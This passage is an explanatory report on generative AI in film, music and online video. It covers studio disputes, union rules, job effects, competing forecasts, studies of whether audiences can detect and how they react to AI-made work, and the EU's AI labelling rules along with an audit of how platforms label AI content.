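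Disney and Paramount began their dispute with ByteDance over Seedance 2.0 by sending cease-and-desist letters in February 2026. Disney also tried licensing, through its abandoned agreement with OpenAI.

Studios have a simpler argument than novelists who sue over training. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* lost because they lacked evidence that AI would harm their market. A studio can put a generated picture of Darth Vader next to a frame from *Star Wars*, so it can object to the generator's output as well as its training. An AI company that wins on training may therefore still be liable for the pictures its generator produces.

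Winning such a case would protect a studio's characters but do little to slow the spread of AI videos, because a generator that blocks Darth Vader can still make videos of kittens, reborn heiresses and soldiers with rifles in the Song dynasty. The studios' better hope is that a victory would make AI companies pay for licences, as the record companies' suits did with Suno and Udio.

### Actors, writers and Tilly Norwood

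AI was a central issue in the 2023 strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors. Under the agreement that ended the writers' strike, AI could not count as an author, and a company could not make a writer use it. The actors' agreement required consent and payment when a producer made a digital replica of a performer. It also required producers to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a synthetic performer, an invented person who resembles nobody in particular. Both agreements expired in mid-2026, so the current rules may differ.

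Consent requirements protect actors whose faces a studio wants to copy, but not background actors whom a studio replaces with a crowd of invented faces, because those faces belong to no one who could refuse. Performers in minor roles therefore depend on the bargaining clause, which is weaker because it only requires the producer to negotiate. Netflix's fifth condition gives them some further protection, but Netflix wrote it and can change it.

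The issue became famous in September 2025, when the comedian Eline Van der Velden presented Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character, as an actress and said that talent agencies were interested. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected that Tilly Norwood was a computer program trained on real performers' work without permission or pay. By August 2026 a Gizmodo article described the project as fizzling out. Van der Velden's idea was that producers would pay to cast a character the public loved, but the article argues that makers of AI dramas don't need to pay extra for a star, invented or real, if generated images are enough to stop people scrolling. If that is right, Tilly Norwood was a minor threat to actors compared with cheap, anonymous AI-generated characters.

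Filmmakers disagree about generative AI. Guillermo del Toro, who directed *Frankenstein* for Netflix, said he would "rather die" than use it, while Kang and Lee suggested in Busan that the objections came mainly from Hollywood. Kathleen Kennedy, the former head of Lucasfilm, has looked for common ground by bringing together executives, actors and technologists. The group's first public framework, in August 2026, favoured AI under human control. Rushfield (2026), who took part in the talks, describes them in *First Look*.

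### Jobs lost, and to what

Netflix announced in October 2026 that it would cut nearly 1,000 jobs, about 6% of its staff, in its largest round of layoffs in years. The company attributed the cuts to "organizational changes" and replaced its head of content at the same time. The announcement is not evidence that automation played a part, though it may have.

Film crews began losing work before AI could have replaced them, since the video generators of 2023 could produce only a few seconds at a time. The cable network FX, which used to count scripted series on American television, found about 600 in 2022 and 516 in 2023. The streaming services had overspent in their race for subscribers, and the strikes then stopped production for months.

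AI could still slow the recovery. The most exposed workers are those who do what Netflix now uses AI for, such as visual effects artists, concept artists and background actors. Some of them lose work when a studio uses AI to make a battle scene with half the staff, but not when AI lets it make a scene it would otherwise have dropped. Reinvesting the savings, as Sarandos has promised, would create other jobs, though probably more for writers, camera crews and leading actors than for the workers AI displaced. Total employment could therefore hold steady while particular trades shrank.

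### Two forecasts

Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded the studio DreamWorks, is launching a studio to make AI films and television, according to TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*. He considered AI output slop until very recently, but changed his mind within a couple of months. He expects lower production costs to bring more films and new kinds of storytelling. On this view, the big studios have prospered because few others could raise $100 million for a film. If a comparable film costs $5 million, thousands of people can make one, and some of them will be better at it than the big studios.

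In the opposing forecast, the studios' real advantages are familiar characters, the money to advertise a film worldwide, and the means to distribute it to cinemas and homes. A familiar name is worth more when a viewer has 10,000 new films to choose from. Paramount's $81 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery makes sense as a bet on this view, since a large catalogue of known titles would be a bad investment if cheaply made newcomers were about to displace it.

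The disagreement depends largely on how much marketing will cost. Suppose a film costs $100 million to make and $60 million to advertise. Cutting production costs by 90% lowers the total from $160 million to $70 million. If the large number of new films then doubles the cost of reaching the same audience, the total rises to $130 million, more than nine tenths of it for advertising. A newcomer could afford to make the film but not to advertise it. Makers of Chinese microdramas have similarly spent much of what AI saved them on buying traffic.

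Few AI-made feature films have been released to paying audiences so far. *Run to the West*, promoted in 2025 as South Korea's first fully AI-assisted feature, failed badly at the box office, and critics disliked its visuals. It is only one film, however, and Katzenberg would presumably agree that the tools used to make it were not ready. *The Gifted* has done better with competition judges. Its AI-generated trailer won a science-fiction contest that puts $2.5 million towards a full-length version. *The Gulf of Aden* may be a fairer test of whether AI saves money, but it has an established director, so its success would not show that outsiders can compete.

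The best evidence for Katzenberg's side is the Chinese microdrama *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, which drew billions of views without a famous character or star. But very few microdramas become hits, and *Armed into the Song Dynasty* was a free serial for phones, not a feature film. On Amazon, AI improved the selection of books in the middle of the market but did not measurably improve it at the top. Hollywood earns much of its money from a few very popular films, so the threat to it would be greater if AI were producing bestsellers.

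For feature films, the evidence so far therefore favours the second forecast, though the case for it is weaker for distribution than for famous characters. The makers of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* reached viewers through a recommendation system, without needing a studio. The companies that own such systems gain from a larger supply of videos, whoever makes them. People already spend more television time on YouTube than on the streaming services of four major Hollywood companies combined, and YouTube doesn't have to finance films to keep that viewing time.

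## Can audiences tell, and do they care?

Netflix's viewers can only guess which of its titles used generative AI. How much that matters to the business depends on whether people notice AI work, whether they think less of it once they know, and whether their opinion changes what they watch. Someone who dislikes AI music can still play it every day without recognising it.

### Telling AI from human work

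In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks and decide which were fully AI-generated. Two were, and Wendel reports that 97% of listeners failed the test. All three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

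Listeners did worse on the test than if they had guessed. Deezer, which commissioned it, did not state the scoring rule, but if listeners had to get all three tracks right, 12.5% would have passed by tossing a coin for each track. Only 3% passed. Many listeners must therefore have shared a wrong impression, for example that one of the AI tracks was by a real band. Three tracks from one genre can show that some AI songs fool almost everyone, but not how often AI songs in general do.

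Tests with more songs give mixed results. Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, played people pairs of songs, one in each pair made with Suno, and found that they picked out the AI song more reliably when the two were similar. *Melody or Machine* (2025) reports that songs from two generators ranked above human-composed ones in blind votes on which of two songs sounded more realistic.

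In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent video clips, half of them real, and the viewers judged 60% correctly. They recognised 79% of the AI clips that animated a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. They took 57% of the Veo 3 clips for real footage, not far below the 64% for genuine clips.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested newer models with five-second silent clips of one person speaking. Their volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, spotted 52.6% of the AI clips and recognised 76% of the real ones. The viewers did better than chance, although the paper describes the 52.6% as close to it. People who were guessing would have called real and AI clips fake equally often, but these viewers called 53% of the AI clips fake and 24% of the real ones.

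Viewers identified about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6 as fake, but fewer than half of those from Veo 3.1. They couldn't tell real footage from clips that LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download, generated from a frame of real video. They called 25% of those clips fake, about the same share as for real footage.

Cloned voices may be even harder to detect. Sarfraz and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time.

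The people in the video tests knew that some clips might be fake, so they were more alert than someone half-watching a feed. But ordinary viewers have sound and often a longer video to judge by. An AI microdrama gives them up to 100 minutes to notice a face changing.

### What a label does to the same work

To measure how knowing an item's origin affects people's reactions, researchers show different people the same item and vary only what they say about its origin. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in Amazon reviews, cites one such experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the label was "AI-generated" instead of "human-created".

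Some of the largest drops in engagement from AI labels come from social media posts. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School with almost 700 participants. On emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, the label "AI-generated" lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points and "AI-enhanced" by about 24. On informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13. Participants reported their own reactions, so the effect on real likes and shares could be quite different.

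The penalty for being known as AI-made was smaller in music. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025, *Perception of AI-Generated Music*) played AI-generated tracks to 178 people. Those who thought they were hearing film soundtracks rated their liking at 3.18 out of 5 on average, while those who knew that AI had composed the tracks rated it at 2.88. After the researchers adjusted for each listener's attitude to AI and other traits, the gap shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant (95% interval −0.02 to 0.43). Much of the penalty may therefore come from people who already dislike AI.

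In two experiments, an AI label did not consistently make audiences respond worse. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, and an AI label did not lower the average rating. Readers enjoyed a story more when they thought more effort had gone into it, even if they believed AI had written it. Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, summarises an experiment in which 479 people saw a screenshot of a TikTok product video. A notice that AI had made the video lowered their opinion of its quality but raised their intention to engage with it, perhaps because AI video was still a novelty. Among people who considered AI very capable, the notice also raised opinions of the video's quality.

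Better work can outweigh the penalty. In Stammer and colleagues' experiment, Suno's tracks scored 0.59 points higher than tracks from a rival generator, Stable Audio, which is about twice the gap between the two descriptions. Genre can matter too. Stammer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI label lowered ratings of classical music but not of electronic music, which already sounded artificial to listeners.

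There is less evidence on whether the penalty fades as people get used to AI work, because these experiments did not follow the same people for months. The Copenhagen researchers tested only a short delay, revealing the use of AI after people had seen an emotional post. The delay reduced the penalty for AI-enhanced posts by about 13 points but made no difference for fully AI-generated ones.

### Hank Green and the phrase that gave him away

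In August 2026 the science educator Hank Green, one of YouTube's most respected creators, said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video about human language. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the phrase is common in AI responses and that fans suspected him of reading an AI-written script. Green denied using a script but admitted using AI in his research. The backlash was so strong that he posted a long reply on Reddit within days. Many other creators and the companies that work with them began to reconsider their own use of AI.

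As in the label experiments, the video didn't change when the audience learned about the AI. But Green said he had used AI only as an aid, which the Copenhagen participants penalised much less than full generation. His case may have been worse because viewers trust him as a teacher and found out through their own suspicion. Admitting it probably didn't help either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in whoever disclosed it.

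Angry comments come from the most engaged fans and are weak evidence that fewer people watched. The phrase "I appreciate the pushback" was also an unreliable sign of AI use, since people used it before chatbots did. Viewers who look for such phrases will sometimes accuse creators who used no AI.

### What people say and what they choose

Polls find that listeners like AI music less than they used to. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, the research company Luminate found that net interest in the use of AI in music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% that November. Net interest is the share of people who are comfortable with it minus the share who are uncomfortable. About a third were indifferent, so a score of −20% means that roughly 43% were uncomfortable and 23% comfortable. Interest fell especially sharply among young listeners.

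In the Ipsos survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated song without listening, and 45% wanted to filter such songs out. Yet 66% said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. Listeners can skip AI songs on principle only if they know AI made them, and many people who moved to Deezer had saved AI songs, probably without knowing it.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a 2024 online quiz in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was human-made and could then name a favourite. The typical respondent got 60% right. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, and 80% of these believed that a person had made it. AI had generated 26 of the 50 pictures, so choosing at random would have given 52%, and strong dislike of AI art lowered the share by only about five points.

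Respondents were also 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after Chen and colleagues controlled for differences between people and between pictures. People may enjoy a picture more when they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Either way, those who dislike AI art tend to think a person made the AI pictures they love, so liking these pictures doesn't challenge their opinion. The quiz ran on a blog whose readers are not typical of the public, and its organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects.

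Labels don't always drive audiences away. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* drew billions of views even though China's notice rule took effect soon after its premiere, and Neuro-sama's fans have always known that the character is an AI. People's stated dislike of AI-made content seems to be a poor guide to what they choose when they aren't told how something was made, and only a partial guide when they are.

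### Trust, sameness and a premium for human work

Critics fear that AI video will make people doubt genuine footage, which would help anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence as fake. Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' test mistook 36% of the real clips for AI, including just over half of the real nature clips. However, both video tests asked people to look for fakes, which invites suspicion, and neither followed viewers' trust over time. It is plausible that people trust real footage less than they used to, but this has not yet been measured.

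Goldberg's measurements found a narrow range of styles among AI stock images, which gives some support to the claim that AI makes culture more uniform. In the Ipsos survey, 51% expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic music, but that is only a forecast by listeners. It is still disputed whether AI has made the songs, films and pictures that people choose more alike.

The third claim is that human work will become more valuable as AI work becomes common. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, expects this to happen on social media. Stammer and colleagues' results give the claim some support. A third group of listeners, who knew only that each track might be by a human or by AI, gave an average rating of 2.87, almost the same as those who knew it was AI. Only describing the tracks as film soundtracks raised the score, though the word "soundtrack" may have made listeners think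 of films they liked. If listeners now suspect that any track may be by AI, proof of a human maker may be worth something. None of these listeners had to pay, so the experiment does not show how much a certificate of human authorship would add to the price.

### The European Union's labelling rules

If people can't reliably recognise AI work but want to know about it, labels are the obvious remedy. In the Ipsos survey, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now imposes two duties, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out in detail:

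- Companies that supply AI generators must put a machine-readable mark in the output, such as hidden data that software can detect.
- People and companies that use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The code is voluntary and includes an optional EU icon.

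The law defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and could pass as genuine. Under the Commission's final guidelines, this includes photorealistic pictures of invented people, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). In films, AI-generated actors and digitally de-aged faces need disclosure, while AI backgrounds and special effects usually don't. Creative works can use a lighter form of disclosure.

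A photorealistic AI microdrama would therefore probably need a notice in Europe. The cartoon kitten on YouTube and an AI-written romance novel probably would not, though the AI tools that made them should still mark their output. The rules also exempt material created before 2 August and people who post in a purely personal capacity.

Platforms that only host other people's posts don't have to disclose deepfakes under Article 50. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and names labelling deepfakes as one way to do it.

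### Missing and lost labels

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how four platforms label AI content. On 21 September they uploaded realistic pictures and videos from ten popular AI tools and checked a day later for automatic labels.

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
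| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |

Of the 17 files, 15 carried detectable marks, so the platforms missed many they could have recognised. The results are still better than in an earlier test by the publication Indicator, where Instagram labelled 14%.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 existing posts by hand. Only 33% of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects such as war, floods and elections had a label applied by the platform, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views. Their definition included realistic fakes made without AI, such as video game footage, so the labeled share of AI deepfakes alone may be higher.

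Most of the original marks were also gone when the researchers downloaded their own posts, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could read. Someone who saves an AI video from one app and uploads it to another may therefore remove the evidence without meaning to.

Viewers can overlook the labels that remain. YouTube and Instagram put some of them only in the description, which takes one or two taps to open. Wessel says that about 0.006% of users engaged with Meta's AI labels, by Meta's own figures. In May 2026, YouTube announced that it would place its labels directly under ordinary videos and on top of Shorts to make them more prominent.

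*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a preprint by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), found that labelling some Instagram-style posts made the unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic. Among 877 participants in Germany, labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about 0.05. The increase is small, but it also helps fakes that the platform fails to label.

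Uploaders have a reason to avoid labels, too. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that YouTube and Spotify say they don't reduce an item's reach when its maker discloses the use of AI. But if people like and share a labelled post less, recommendation systems will show it to fewer people, so an uploader who hides the use of AI will reach a larger audience.
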